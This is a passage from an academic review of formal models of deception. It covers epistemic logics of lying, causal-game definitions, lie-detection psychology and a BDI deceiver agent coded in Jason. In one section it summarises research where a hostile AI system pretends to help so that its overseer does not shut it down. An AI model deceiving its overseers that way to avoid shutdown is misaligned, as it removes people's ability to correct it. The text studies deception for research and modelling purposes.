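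The credulous analyst discards the only situation left. Since no situations remain, every statement is trivially true in all of them, and the analyst believes everything, including both that the attack will come in the north and that it won't. A simulation should treat this as an error rather than a state of mind. The revising analyst avoids it by ranking situations from more to less plausible, and can return to one that had seemed ruled out. A bank clerk in the film *The Invention of Lying* does much the same when her screen shows that a customer has $300 but he says he has $800. She pays out $800 and apologises for the computer's error.

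The word "sceptical" is too strong here, because a sceptical listener rejects only what contradicts their existing beliefs and accepts any other lie. In the original northern attack, the analyst has no view on E, so all three listeners believe the source. To model an analyst who doubts sources in general, the modeller has to let the analyst consider it possible that the source is lying.

Dynamic logic is most useful when agents lie about what they know. For example, someone whispers 2 to Anne and 3 to Bill, and both know that their numbers are consecutive and that neither is below 0. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. Bill doesn't know hers either, but says that he does. Anne reasons that Bill could know only if he had 1, so she wrongly announces that she now knows his number. Bill learns from her announcement that she has 2, because with 4 she could not have believed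 him, and so his lie has become true. An interrogator who pretends to know more than they do can learn something in the same way, and a model that treats statements as fixed facts could not show how.

(In an earlier version, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, in *On the Logic of Lying*, treat the liar as an outside observer whose beliefs the model need not represent. This is enough to study an audience, but not two agents who lie to each other.)

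### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception for agents whose beliefs nobody can observe. A structural causal game is a graph whose arrows show which chance events, decisions and payoffs affect which others, and what each agent can observe when it decides. The modeller can change part of the graph and calculate what the agents would have done.

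In their war game, a signaller's army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. The signaller knows which it is and either defends or retreats. The target sees this move but not the army's strength, and then decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 point for attacking a weak army or for leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 points if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 point for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

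In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller earns 2 points by defending but would earn only 1 by retreating, because the target would attack.

Let φ be the proposition that the army is strong. Ward and colleagues say that an agent believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true, and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The target does not attack, just as it would not if it knew the army was strong, but it would attack if it knew the army was weak. It therefore believes φ, and this belief is false when the army is weak.

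The modeller tests what the signaller intends by asking whether it would still defend if the outcome it wanted were already guaranteed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) applies this test by fixing the target's policy so that the target never attacks. A weak signaller would then retreat and earn 3 points instead of 2. It defends in the original game only to prevent an attack, so it intends the target not to attack.

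The signaller deceives the target about φ if these conditions all hold:

1. The signaller intends to bring about the target's decision.
2. The target believes φ, and φ is false.
3. The signaller does not believe φ.

The signaller defends whether the army is strong or weak, so its behaviour doesn't depend on φ and it meets the last condition. All the conditions hold whenever the army is weak, which is in 10% of games.

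Two other examples show what the conditions exclude. In the first, a submarine crew honestly signals the position of a minefield to another submarine, but noise garbles the message. The signallers wanted the other crew to choose a safe course, so they didn't intend the decision that crew made. In the second, a tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time mistakenly calls a ball in. The umpire believes the call, so the last condition fails.

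The war game also shows how far these definitions can depart from ordinary usage. The signaller has seen that its army is weak, but it would defend whether the army was weak or strong, so under the behavioural definition it doesn't believe that the army is weak. In Sakama and colleagues' terms, it is bullshitting rather than lying. To tell liars from bullshitters, a modeller would have to look for another decision that does depend on what the signaller knows, such as whether it prepares to retreat.

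The example also conflicts with Skyrms's theory. Since strong and weak armies both defend, seeing a defence leaves the probability that the army is strong at 0.9. The signal carries log₂(0.9/0.9) = 0 bits about the army's strength, so Skyrms would find no misinformation in it. Ward and colleagues count it as deception because a weak signaller keeps the target from learning the truth. Their definition is therefore better for studying concealment. However, they describe deception as causing a false belief, and here the target would have left the army alone even without a signal.

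The modeller has to give the analyst a decision, such as where to send the reserves, to turn the northern attack into a causal game. The analyst believes N if they send the reserves north but would have sent them south on learning that N was false. If they send the reserves north because the southern roads are flooded, they would do so whether or not N was true, so the modeller cannot infer from the game that they have any belief about N. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that treating belief as all or nothing loses precision.

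In an earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) avoid beliefs and intentions altogether and ask whether an agent has an incentive to deceive. In their main example, an AI system is equally likely to share human goals or oppose them, and a person decides whether to shut it down after seeing whether it helps. The system gains 10 points if it stays on and loses 10 if the person shuts it down, while helping or refusing changes its score by only 1 point. A hostile system therefore gets 10 − 1 = 9 points if it helps and stays on, but 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses and is shut down. In the equilibrium they study, every system helps and the person never shuts one down, whereas a person who could see the system's goals would shut down the hostile half. This difference indicates an incentive to deceive. A designer can check for this incentive before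 building the system, but finding it doesn't show that any particular system has deceived anyone.

### One agent in both roles

Self-deception is a good test for these definitions because one agent has to be both deceiver and target. If the source fills both roles in the formula for deception by lying, it has to believe ¬E as the liar and E as the victim. The logic doesn't allow contradictory beliefs, so no agent can succeed in deceiving itself by lying.

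An agent can sometimes try to deceive itself without contradiction. Sakama and colleagues prove that lying to oneself is contradictory only if the agent is "rationally balanced", meaning that it doesn't intend to give up any belief it holds. A general who expects defeat and tries to talk himself into optimism isn't rationally balanced, but he doesn't contradict himself. Even a rationally balanced agent can bullshit to itself, because it has no belief about the claim to give up. It still can't deceive itself this way, because the formula would require it both to believe the claim and not to believe it.

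The other formalisms have the same problem. Van Ditmarsch found that if the liar's beliefs change in the same way as the listener's, the liar comes to believe the lie and ends up with inconsistent beliefs. He therefore gives the speaker and listener separate rules, which apply only when the two are different agents. In a causal game, the last two conditions would require the same agent both to believe φ and not to believe it.

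One way to avoid the contradiction is to add time. Someone might write a false diary entry, forget the truth and believe the entry years later. They hold the two beliefs at different times, which is consistent, but this is more like deceiving a stranger than ordinary self-deception, in which the person seems to avoid the truth all along.

A modeller can get closer to the ordinary case by letting agents be wrong about their own beliefs. The formula Bₛ ¬E ∧ Bₛ Bₛ E means that the source believes the equipment is in the south, but believes that they believe it is in the north. Sakama and colleagues' axioms rule this out because they give every agent perfect knowledge of its own beliefs. Without those axioms the formula is consistent, and a program could keep one list of beliefs that guides its actions and another that it uses to answer questions about its beliefs. In the original logic liars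 always know they are lying, but that result would no longer hold.

### Lies told with partial disbelief

The formulas poorly fit a source who thinks there is a 20% chance that the equipment has moved north but reports that it has. If belief requires certainty, the source believes neither E nor ¬E, and the report counts as bullshit. But most people would call the report a lie, because the source thinks it is probably false and wants the analyst to accept it. *Lying, more or less* (Trpin, Dobrosovestnova and Götzendorfer, 2020) therefore counts a statement as a lie if the speaker gives it a probability below 0.5 and intends to deceive. One of its examples is a weather forecaster who sees a 30% chance of rain and predicts rain to keep the golf course empty.

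They simulated what such lies do to a listener over time. A magician picks one of 11 coins, whose chances of landing heads run from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and tosses it 500 times. Before each toss the magician makes a prediction. The player has to work out which coin it is from the tosses and the predictions, and trusts the magician according to this rule:

trust = (correct predictions + 1) / (all predictions + 2)

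After three correct predictions and seven wrong ones, trust is 4/12, or about 0.33. At 0.5 the player ignores the predictions, and near 0 the player takes them to mean the opposite.

When the magician always names the less likely side, every prediction for a two-headed coin is wrong, so the player soon learns to reverse them. Predictions for a fair coin are right half the time, and the player ignores them. Lies did the most damage when the magician was between 60% and 90% sure that the prediction was false. This was still true when the player began by trusting the magician for up to 50 tosses. Across all the coins and frequencies of lying, players who listened to a magician telling lies in this range failed to give the true coin even a 50% probability in 19% of runs, while players who ignored the magician always gave it at least that much.

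For example, if a coin lands heads 80% of the time and the magician always says "tails", the player's trust settles near 0.2, and the player treats each "tails" as a hint of heads. The player expects to hear "tails" with probability 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68 if it is the 80% coin, but 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.74 if it is the 90% coin. Each time the magician says "tails", the odds of the 90% coin over the 80% coin rise by about 9%, while an average toss lowers them by only about 4%, so the player ends up confident in the wrong coin.

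So the damage comes largely from the player's method, which treats the same prediction as fresh evidence 500 times. A player who noticed that the magician always says "tails" would learn nothing from hearing it again. The choice of coins also matters. Lies about the 90% coin do little harm because the only coin more biased towards heads has two heads, and the first tails rules it out. If the set included a 95% coin, the same calculation would move the player's estimate towards it. The simulation is better evidence about listeners who mechanically correct for a source's record than about which lies are worst in general.

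### What each formalism can express

| Formalism | Can express | Cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Logic of dishonesty (Sakama and colleagues) | The difference between lies, bullshit, withholding and half-truths; what the speaker wants the listener to believe | How the listener's beliefs change; degrees of belief; a duty to speak |
| Dynamic logic of lying (van Ditmarsch) | How each statement changes beliefs, including beliefs about what others know | Intention to deceive; trust that grows or shrinks gradually |
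| Structural causal games (Ward and colleagues) | Deception by agents without readable beliefs; the reason for a decision | Beliefs that affect no decision; degrees of belief |
| Graded lies (Trpin and colleagues) | Partial disbelief; trust based on a source's record | Why the liar lies; what each agent thinks the other believes |

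## Setting the agents' traits from research on human liars and their targets

In all four formalisms, the modeller has to choose some of the numbers. To simulate the northern attack, these include how readily the analyst believes a source, how often the analyst wonders whether the source is lying, how much the source's manner reveals, and how much effort lying takes. Psychologists have made hundreds of measurements of how well people spot lies. They know much less about how often people try to spot them, and they disagree about whether lying is harder than telling the truth.

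### How well people detect lies

The standard estimate of how well people detect lies comes from *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), which combined 206 published and unpublished reports covering 24,483 judges and 6,651 messages. In a typical experiment, about 40 people, usually students, each judged 16 strangers who spoke for just under a minute. Half of the messages were lies. The judges had no training, no lie detector and no chance to check facts. On average they were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly judged 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

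Accuracy at detecting lies hardly changes with the circumstances. After Bond and DePaulo allow for chance differences between samples, the standard deviation of average accuracy across studies is only 4.5 percentage points. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors did no better than other people who judged the same messages. People who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and 53% or 54% of the time when they could hear the speaker. Seeing the speaker beforehand raised accuracy from about 52% to 56%.

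Studies differ more in how suspicious the judges were. Where judges caught more lies they also disbelieved more truths, so a modeller needs two numbers for each target, one for the ability to tell lies from truths and one for suspicion. Suppose each statement gives the target an impression of honesty, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Lies average 0 and truths average 0.24, which is Bond and DePaulo's estimate of the gap. The target believes any statement whose impression is above a threshold:

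| Threshold | Truths believed | Lies disbelieved | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 (typical judge) | 61% | 48% | 55% |
| 0.5 (suspicious judge) | 40% | 69% | 54% |

A wary analyst should therefore get a higher threshold and the same gap. The analyst's relationship with the source should also change the threshold but not the gap. In Bond and DePaulo's data, people talking to the speaker judged about 65% of messages truthful, compared with about 56% for onlookers, but in controlled experiments they were not significantly better or worse at telling lies from truths. The threshold should therefore be lower for an analyst talking to the source than for one reading the transcript.

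### Weak cues

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) compared the behaviour that makes people seem deceptive with the behaviour that accompanies lying. The two overlapped a good deal, and the paper concluded that the main problem is that the signs are weak. People's descriptions of how they detect lies are a poor guide to how they do it. People all over the world believe that liars avoid eye contact, as the communication researcher Timothy Levine (2018) notes, but eye contact has little effect on whom they disbelieve.

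*Cues to deception* (2003), by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, combines 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues to lying. Liars were less forthcoming than truth tellers, seemed more tense, and told stories that were less compelling and had fewer ordinary imperfections. But about three quarters of the cues had no clear link to lying. Liars gave fewer details, by 0.30 standard deviations, and spoke at a higher pitch, by 0.21, while eye contact differed by 0.01. A listener who measured pitch perfectly and used only that would correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time.

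Even these figures may be too high. In a study with 20 liars and 20 truth tellers, a difference must reach about 0.64 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If journals print only significant results, a true difference of 0.1 will appear in print as 0.64 or more. Timothy Luke simulated this problem in *Lessons From Pinocchio* and concluded that publication bias, low statistical power and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated the reported strength of many cues.

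In a model, cues like these determine leakage, the signs that a deceiver gives unintentionally and that contradict the message. In most models, leakage should be close to zero for an ordinary liar. The cues in DePaulo's data were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake, which is some reason to raise leakage for a source with a lot to lose. But Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers also look less honest when they are telling the truth. In silent video, judges believed 54% of messages from unmotivated speakers and 47% from motivated ones. A model in which only liars get nervous would make high-stakes lies too easy to catch.

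### When lies are rare

The figure of 54% applies only when half of the statements are lies. Because people are better at recognising truths than lies, which Levine calls the veracity effect, their accuracy depends on the mixture. Suppose an analyst reads 1,000 reports, of which 100 are lies, and judges them like an average participant:

| | Honest reports | Lies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst believes | 549 | 53 | 602 |
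| Analyst disbelieves | 351 | 47 | 398 |

The analyst is right about 596 reports, or roughly 60%, whereas an analyst who believed every report would be right 90% of the time. Of the 398 reports the analyst calls lies, only 47, or about 12%, are lies. Since 10% of all the reports are lies, the analyst's verdict adds almost no information.

Bond and DePaulo similarly estimate that accuracy would be about 60% where almost nobody lies and 48% where almost everybody does. They add that this estimate assumes people are no more suspicious where lying is common. In practice, people have some idea of where to expect lies, and liars who can choose will go where their targets are most trusting. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind, because nearly all the original experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies.

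A modeller should therefore give the target separate accuracy rates for truths and lies, not a fixed overall accuracy of 54%. Overall accuracy will then change automatically as lying becomes more or less common.

### Why targets believe

According to Levine's truth-default theory, people usually believe what they hear because the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. They consider it only when something triggers the thought, such as an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a contradiction, a clash with known facts or a warning from someone else. If the trigger is strong enough, the listener becomes suspicious and looks for evidence. They conclude that the speaker lied if they find enough, and otherwise may stay suspicious or go back to believing the speaker. Levine thinks believing by default serves people well because most communication is honest and a few prolific liars tell most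 of the lies.

The model of the northern attack needs two thresholds to represent this. The analyst believes the source's remark about the bridging equipment unless a prompt crosses the threshold for suspicion. The analyst compares the remark with photographs and other reports only if that happens, and rejects it if the evidence against it crosses a second, higher threshold.

Experiments are a poor guide to how often people become suspicious, because the researcher's question raises the possibility of a lie. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, reports that people seldom judge honesty in typical deception experiments unless someone asks them to. How often agents become suspicious can determine whether lying persists in a model of a population. In the earlier toy example, lying gained points on average as long as analysts caught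 fewer than 37.5% of lies. If analysts consider the possibility of a lie in every report and catch 47% of lies, a lie loses 0.76 points on average and lying should die out. But if they consider it in only one report in five, they catch about 9%, and a lie gains about 2.2 points. They would have to consider it in about 80% of reports before lying stopped gaining points. This calculation favours the analysts, because it assumes they can punish every lie they disbelieve.

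Levine also argues that accuracy is slightly above 50% because a few people give themselves away when they lie, though most lie well. Judges disbelieve 39% of truths and 47% of lies. If they disbelieve 39% of lies by competent liars and all lies by transparent ones, about 13% of lies would have to be transparent. A model in which every liar shows slight signs of lying fits these averages equally well, but the two models give different results over time. If analysts stop using sources they have caught lying, the transparent liars soon disappear, and those who remain are as believable as honest sources. If every liar shows slight signs, even the best liar runs a slightly higher risk of being disbelieved than an honest source with every report.

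*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares truth-default theory with its main rival, the adaptive lie detector account. On the rival account, listeners weigh the signs in a particular statement against what they know about such statements in general, roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, rather than starting from a default of belief. When the signs are weak, they rely on general knowledge, and since most statements are true, they usually believe what they are told. In the example above, an analyst's impression that a report is a lie raises the chance that it is one from 10% to 12%, so an analyst who reasoned this way would believe every report.

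The two theories predict different behaviour where lying is common. If 60% of reports are lies, an impression of dishonesty raises the chance of a lie to 64%, and an impression of honesty lowers it only to 57%. An analyst who knows the rate and follows the adaptive account would therefore reject every report. One who follows truth-default theory would keep believing reports until something prompted suspicion, which a warning about the rate could do. An early experiment by Levine and Steven McCornack suggests that suspicion has a limited effect. They made some participants highly suspicious, and Levine recalls that even they leaned towards belief.

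The source of the bias is unsettled in both theories. *The Source of the Truth Bias* reports four experiments. In the first three, how long people had to think did not explain why the bias declined. The fourth supported the idea that people believe statements that seem internally consistent. A consistency check would be easy to program, because a BDI agent can compare a new statement with the speaker's earlier ones. It also fits either theory, since Levine counts contradictions among the prompts for suspicion.

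Language models have their own biases when judging whether statements are true. Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025), in *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, had eight models make 4,800 such judgements. Models trained to reason at length were less inclined to judge statements true than the other models were, but still more inclined than people. Several advanced models recognised truths well and lies poorly. Much stronger models have come out since, so a modeller who uses one as the analyst should measure how often it recognises truths and how often it recognises lies, using statements like those in the simulation. Putting the human rates in the model's instructions would not guarantee that it matched them.

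### How deceivers manage a conversation

In most of the experiments behind the 54% figure, the target sees a finished message. David Buller and Judee Burgoon's interpersonal deception theory (1996) describes what happens when the target can answer. The deceiver manages the content of the message, their own behaviour and the impression they make, but signs of arousal, unpleasant feelings and mental effort may still show despite this effort. The target's suspicion shows in their questions or tone, and the deceiver notices and adjusts. Skilled deceivers do more of this managing and give fewer involuntary signs.

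In the northern attack, the analyst might ask which road the equipment took. An unskilled source hesitates, and the analyst asks for the date. A skilled source notices the analyst's doubt and offers a convincing detail about a traffic jam. To simulate this, the modeller has to update each agent's estimate of the other after every turn, so a model with only one question and one answer is not enough.

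DePaulo and two colleagues objected that the theory lacks a central explanatory mechanism. Its lack of numbers is just as awkward for a modeller. For example, it predicts that deceivers fear detection less when targets expect honesty, but not how much less. The evidence for leakage is also thin. An older idea held that people control their faces better than their bodies, so lies should show in the body. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who saw only the face detected lies about as poorly as those who saw only the body.

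The deceiver's fear depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, and that estimate may be wrong. In *Why Don't People Lie More*, students recorded a true and a false video about news events and were rewarded if viewers believed them. The students expected viewers to believe 67% of the true videos and 51% of the false ones, but viewers could barely tell them apart. A deceiver that overestimates how well its target can tell lies from truth will sometimes tell the truth when a lie would have benefited it. The modeller should store the deceiver's estimate of the target's ability separately from the target's real ability.

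In the late 1980s, McCornack described to participants situations that had led other people to lie and asked how they would respond, without telling them to lie. He expected to sort the answers into truths and lies, but most of them mixed true and false elements. According to his later theory, information manipulation theory 2 (McCornack and colleagues, 2014), such mixtures arise because speakers build sentences piece by piece from whatever comes to mind. If a piece would cause trouble, the speaker leaves it out, makes it vague, changes the subject or replaces it with something false, usually whichever is easiest. The speaker may form the intention to deceive only halfway through a sentence.

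A source describing a drive past the depot might mention the fuel trucks, remember that the bridging equipment was standing next to them, and move on to the weather without mentioning it. The source would then have deceived the listener while saying only true things. McCornack and colleagues regard omission as the most common form of deception, and nearly impossible to detect unless the listener already knows what is missing. A program based on this theory would compose the answer item by item, checking whether disclosing each one would cause problems and recording an intention for it. The logical formulas in the previous section attach one intention to a whole statement, so they would misrepresent a source who began honestly and then decided to hide something.

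### Whether lying takes more effort

Buller and Burgoon hold that deceiving takes more mental effort than telling the truth, whether the deceiver lies, conceals or evades the question. McCornack and colleagues hold that deceiving is often easier when the truth would cause trouble, and that people deceive for that reason. The disagreement affects any model in which effort limits what an agent can do. If lying takes more effort, questioning a source for longer should expose liars, but if it takes less, tired sources should lie more.

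People who are told to answer simple questions falsely usually take longer than when they answer truthfully, which seems to favour Buller and Burgoon. But these experiments leave out the conditions that McCornack's theory is about, since telling the truth has no bad consequences for the participant and the experimenter has chosen the lie. Bond and DePaulo found that unprepared lies were slightly easier to detect than prepared ones, by 0.14 standard deviations. This suggests that preparation helps liars, perhaps by reducing effort. Both theories allow for that, and the finding does not show whether an unprepared lie is harder to tell than an awkward truth.

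The two sides are partly comparing different things. Inventing a story is probably harder than recalling a harmless fact, and leaving out a fact is probably easier than explaining it to someone who will be angry. A modeller can represent both by charging for the work involved. Suppose recalling a fact costs 1 unit, inventing one costs 2, and checking an answer against each earlier invention costs 1:

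| Source's report | Initial cost | Cost after two more questions |
|---|---|---|
| Four true facts | 4 | 6 |
| Four true facts, one needing a delicate explanation (3 extra units) | 7 | 9 |
| Three true facts, the fourth left out | 3 | 5 if neither question touches on it |
| Three true facts and one invention | 5 | 12 if both answers need new inventions |

The liar begins with less effort than the source who has to explain an awkward truth, and ends with more. These costs are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones in a form that a modeller could use. But the example suggests that effort should depend on the type of deception and the length of the questioning. A single extra charge for every lie would decide the dispute in Buller and Burgoon's favour before the simulation began. Modellers should at least run the simulation with the charge reversed. (Sarkadi and colleagues' deceiver,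 which comes next, draws on these communication theories.)

### Interviewers who hold back evidence

According to Bond and DePaulo, people who describe how they discovered a lie seldom mention the liar's behaviour. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. Interviewers can make better use of such evidence by holding back what they know. Suppose the analyst has a photograph showing that the bridging equipment was in the south on Tuesday. If the analyst shows it first, a lying source can say the equipment left on Wednesday. If the analyst first asks what the source saw during the week, the source may claim to have watched it go north on Monday, which the photograph contradicts. An honest source has no reason to avoid the truth and will probably mention the depot unprompted.

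Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this method in *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (2006). They trained half of 82 police trainees to use it, and each trainee then interviewed a mock suspect who was either lying or telling the truth. The trained interviewers judged about 85% of the suspects correctly, and the untrained interviewers about 56%. Liars contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, so the training seems to have worked by creating a better cue to lying than anything in the liars' manner.

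The size of the gain is uncertain because each group had about 41 interviews. Luke and colleagues later tried similar training with experienced American officers, in *Training in the Strategic Use of Evidence Technique* (2016). Accuracy was about 65% with the training and 43% without it. The improvement was again large, but the trained officers were much less accurate than the Swedish trainees, so it would be risky to give every trained analyst in a model 85% accuracy.

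Even that accuracy would not remove the base-rate problem. If 100 of 1,000 reports were lies, and an analyst judged 85% of truths and 85% of lies correctly, the analyst would catch 85 lies and reject 135 honest reports. About 39% of the rejected reports would be lies, which is far better than 12% but still a minority. To use the method, the analyst also needs evidence that bears on the story and that the source doesn't know about. A model should therefore represent the photograph, who knows about it and when the analyst reveals it, and let any contradiction follow from the source's answers. A source who guesses that there is a photograph can then avoid contradicting it, which would be impossible if the modeller only raised the analyst's accuracy.

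### From findings to parameters

| Finding | Parameter | Starting value | Quality of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recognise 61% of truths and 47% of lies | Target's ability to tell them apart, and threshold for belief | Gap of 0.24; threshold of −0.04 | Good for strangers' short statements when someone asks for a judgement |
| Experts do no better than others | Effect of expertise on ability | None | Good for judging behaviour, but not for questioning with evidence |
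| People believe those they are talking to more readily | Threshold in conversation | Lower, so that the target believes about 65% of messages | Fair |
| People seldom consider lying unprompted | Chance that a statement prompts suspicion | Low; try a wide range | No good estimate |
| Most cues are weak or absent | Leakage | Close to zero | Good that it is small; poor for any single cue |
| A few people tell most lies | Spread of lying across agents | Very uneven | Fair for the pattern; the rate depends on the setting |
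| Speakers expect viewers to believe 51% of their lies | Deceiver's expected success | About 50% | One experiment with students |
| Skilled deceivers leak less and adapt better | Deceiver's skill | Vary it | No good estimate |
| Researchers disagree about the effort of lying | Cognitive load of each type of deception | Try higher and lower than for the truth | No good estimate, even of the direction |
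| Holding back evidence exposes contradictions | What evidence the target has, and when the target reveals it | Set by the scenario | Fair that it helps; poor for how much |
| Language models differ in their readiness to believe | Language-model target's rates for truths and lies | Measure for each model | No good general estimate |

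## Building a deceiver that reasons about its target's beliefs

Besides the traits in the previous section, a deceiver needs a way to decide what to say based on what it knows about its target. Sarkadi and colleagues, whose 2019 model is behind the northern attack, wrote such a procedure for BDI agents and implemented it. They took trust and communicative skill from interpersonal deception theory. The idea that a speaker gives part of the information and relies on the listener to work out the rest came from information manipulation theory 2.

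### Before the analyst asks

One precondition of the model is that the analyst knows they are missing some information, here whether the bridging equipment has moved north (E), because otherwise they would not ask. Sarkadi and colleagues consider this a weak requirement, since a deceiver could also volunteer E to an analyst who had never wondered about it.

The analyst must also start out unaware of N, the conclusion that the attack will come in the north. If they already believed N, the deceiver's answer could not cause the belief. If they already believed the opposite, they would have to decide which belief to give up, and the model has no procedure for that. Read literally, this precondition is odd, because the analyst already accepts the rule "if E, then N" and so must have thought of a northern attack. It makes more sense if "unaware" means that the analyst has no opinion about N, the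 requirement noted earlier.

The remaining precondition, also mentioned earlier, is that the deceiver has a theory of mind of the analyst.

### From question to conclusion

When the analyst asks about the equipment, the deceiver runs the simulation described earlier on each possible answer. It finds that only the answer E leads the analyst to N.

The simulation assumes that the analyst will believe whatever the deceiver says. The deceiver accounts for the risk of disbelief in the next step, when it estimates its chance of success and compares it with a threshold that represents its character. If the estimate is high enough, the deceiver gives the deceptive answer. Otherwise it picks at random from the answers that would not lead to N. In the northern attack, the only such answer is the truth.

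If the deceiver could also say that the equipment had gone east, it might give up on deceiving the analyst about N and then, choosing an answer at random, tell a pointless lie. The working program's rules avoid this by requiring a deceiver that gives up to answer truthfully or admit that it doesn't know.

The analyst's procedure is shorter. After hearing the answer, the analyst compares their trust in the source with their own threshold. If trust is high enough, they add the answer to their beliefs; otherwise they add its opposite. Then they draw the conclusions that follow. The analyst never simulates the deceiver, and Sarkadi and colleagues leave adding that ability for future work.

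The deceiver's simulation also uses "negation as failure", a programming rule that treats a statement as false if the program cannot derive it. In one of the paper's derivations, the simulated analyst hears that E is false and therefore believes that N is false, which doesn't follow from the rule. The mistake is harmless when the deceiver only has to predict whether the analyst would believe N. But if the analyst also had to position troops, the program would need to distinguish having no evidence of a northern attack from having evidence that there won't be one.

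### Nested beliefs in Jason

Sarkadi and colleagues wrote the program in Jason, a language for BDI agents. With the names changed to fit the northern attack, these lines belong to the deceiver:

```
believes(analyst, inference(n, e))
believes(Ag, C) :- believes(Ag, inference(C, P)) & believes(Ag, P)
```

The first line means that the deceiver believes the analyst can infer N from E, with the conclusion written first in the brackets. The second line is a general rule, in which ":-" means "if" and the capitalised names stand for any agent or statement. The rule attributes a conclusion to any agent that believes the premise and accepts the inference. When the deceiver supposes `believes(analyst, e)`, the rule produces `believes(analyst, n)`. A similar rule works backwards from the belief the deceiver wants the analyst to hold to the belief it must plant.

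The program distinguishes between the deceiver knowing that the analyst has no view on E and the deceiver not knowing what the analyst thinks. The deceiver lies only in the first case, when it believes both that the analyst doesn't believe E and that the analyst doesn't believe the opposite.

Jason also labels each belief with its source, so an analyst who accepts a report of E from the deceiver stores `e[source(deceiver)]`. But if the deceiver truthfully says that E is false, a distrustful analyst stores the same belief with the same label. The analyst then uses another rule to infer from the label that the deceiver believes E. A modeller who counted lies from these labels would count the honest answer as a lie, so the program should also record the original messages.

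### One question, four outcomes

The deceiver's estimate of success depends on how much the analyst trusts it, how skilled it is at reading that trust, and how confident it is in its picture of the analyst's beliefs. In the paper's worked example, these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8:

estimated success = trust × skill × confidence = 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.256

A "reckless" deceiver lies if the estimate is at least 0.25, while a "cautious" one requires 0.75. Similarly, a "credulous" analyst believes a source if trust is at least 0.25, while a "sceptical" one requires 0.75. The same numbers therefore lead to four outcomes:

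| | Credulous analyst | Sceptical analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless deceiver falsely says E | Believes E and concludes N, so the lie works | Believes E is false and doesn't conclude N, so the lie fails |
| Cautious deceiver truthfully denies E | Believes E is false and doesn't conclude N | Believes E and concludes N, although the deceiver told the truth |

In the bottom right case, the deceiver plans to say E but switches to the truth because 0.256 is below its threshold. The analyst then reverses the true answer because trust of 0.4 is below the analyst's own threshold.

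This outcome is common in the model. Skill and confidence cannot exceed 1, so the estimate of success cannot exceed the analyst's trust. A cautious deceiver therefore lies only when trust is at least 0.75, and then even a sceptic believes the lie. When trust is below 0.75, the deceiver always tells the truth and the sceptic always believes the opposite, so every sceptic who distrusts it ends up believing N.

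Suppose that trust, skill and confidence are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A cautious deceiver then misleads a sceptic by telling the truth in 75% of cases and by lying in 0.3%. When a reckless deceiver meets a credulous analyst, telling the truth still misleads in 25% of cases, because a credulous analyst also reverses answers when trust is below 0.25. Lying misleads in 16%. Real values would not be spread so evenly, but the calculation shows that scepticism is not the only cause of the problem.

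### Whether the sceptic has been deceived

Under the paper's two definitions, compared earlier, this case counts as a successful deception but not as a deception. The cautious deceiver still wants the analyst to believe N, but it chooses the truthful answer because it expects that answer not to produce that belief, so it desires the belief without intending to cause it.

The paper also labels the case inconsistently, as deception in its table of outcomes and as a failed attempt not to deceive in its diagram. The definition based on intention gives the better answer, because the sceptic's own rule for handling distrust turned a true answer into a false belief.

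Sarkadi returned to such cases in a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (edited by Castagna, Mosca and colleagues, 2020). He argues that models should represent unintended deception because people need to decide whether to hold an agent responsible for what it causes. This is a good reason to record such cases, but not to call them deception. A modeller could instead count the false beliefs that deceivers tried to cause separately from those they wanted but did not try to cause.

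A small change to the program would turn the case into intentional deception. The deceiver currently simulates an analyst who believes every answer. If the programmer made the simulated analyst believe the opposite of each answer, denying E would lead to N in the simulation, and the deceiver could choose the truthful denial for that reason. Sarkadi and colleagues say that exploiting sceptics on purpose would require a higher-order theory of mind than their agents have. That is true if the deceiver has to represent the analyst's belief that the deceiver is lying, but a simple rule about how the analyst reacts would produce the same behaviour.

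### Testing the numbers

Multiplying trust by skill gives strange results for clumsy deceivers. Sarkadi and colleagues treat skill as the ability to read the analyst's trust, so low skill should make the deceiver's estimate less accurate, but in the formula it always lowers the estimate. With skill of 0.2, estimated success in the example falls to 0.064, and even a reckless deceiver tells the truth.

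A modeller could instead use skill to weight the analyst's real trust against a default guess of 0.5. A deceiver with skill of 0.2 would then estimate trust as 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.48, and its chance of success as 0.48 × 0.8, or about 0.38. It would lie because it overestimated the analyst's trust. Unlike the published formula, which makes unskilled deceivers honest, this one lets them overestimate their chances and get caught.

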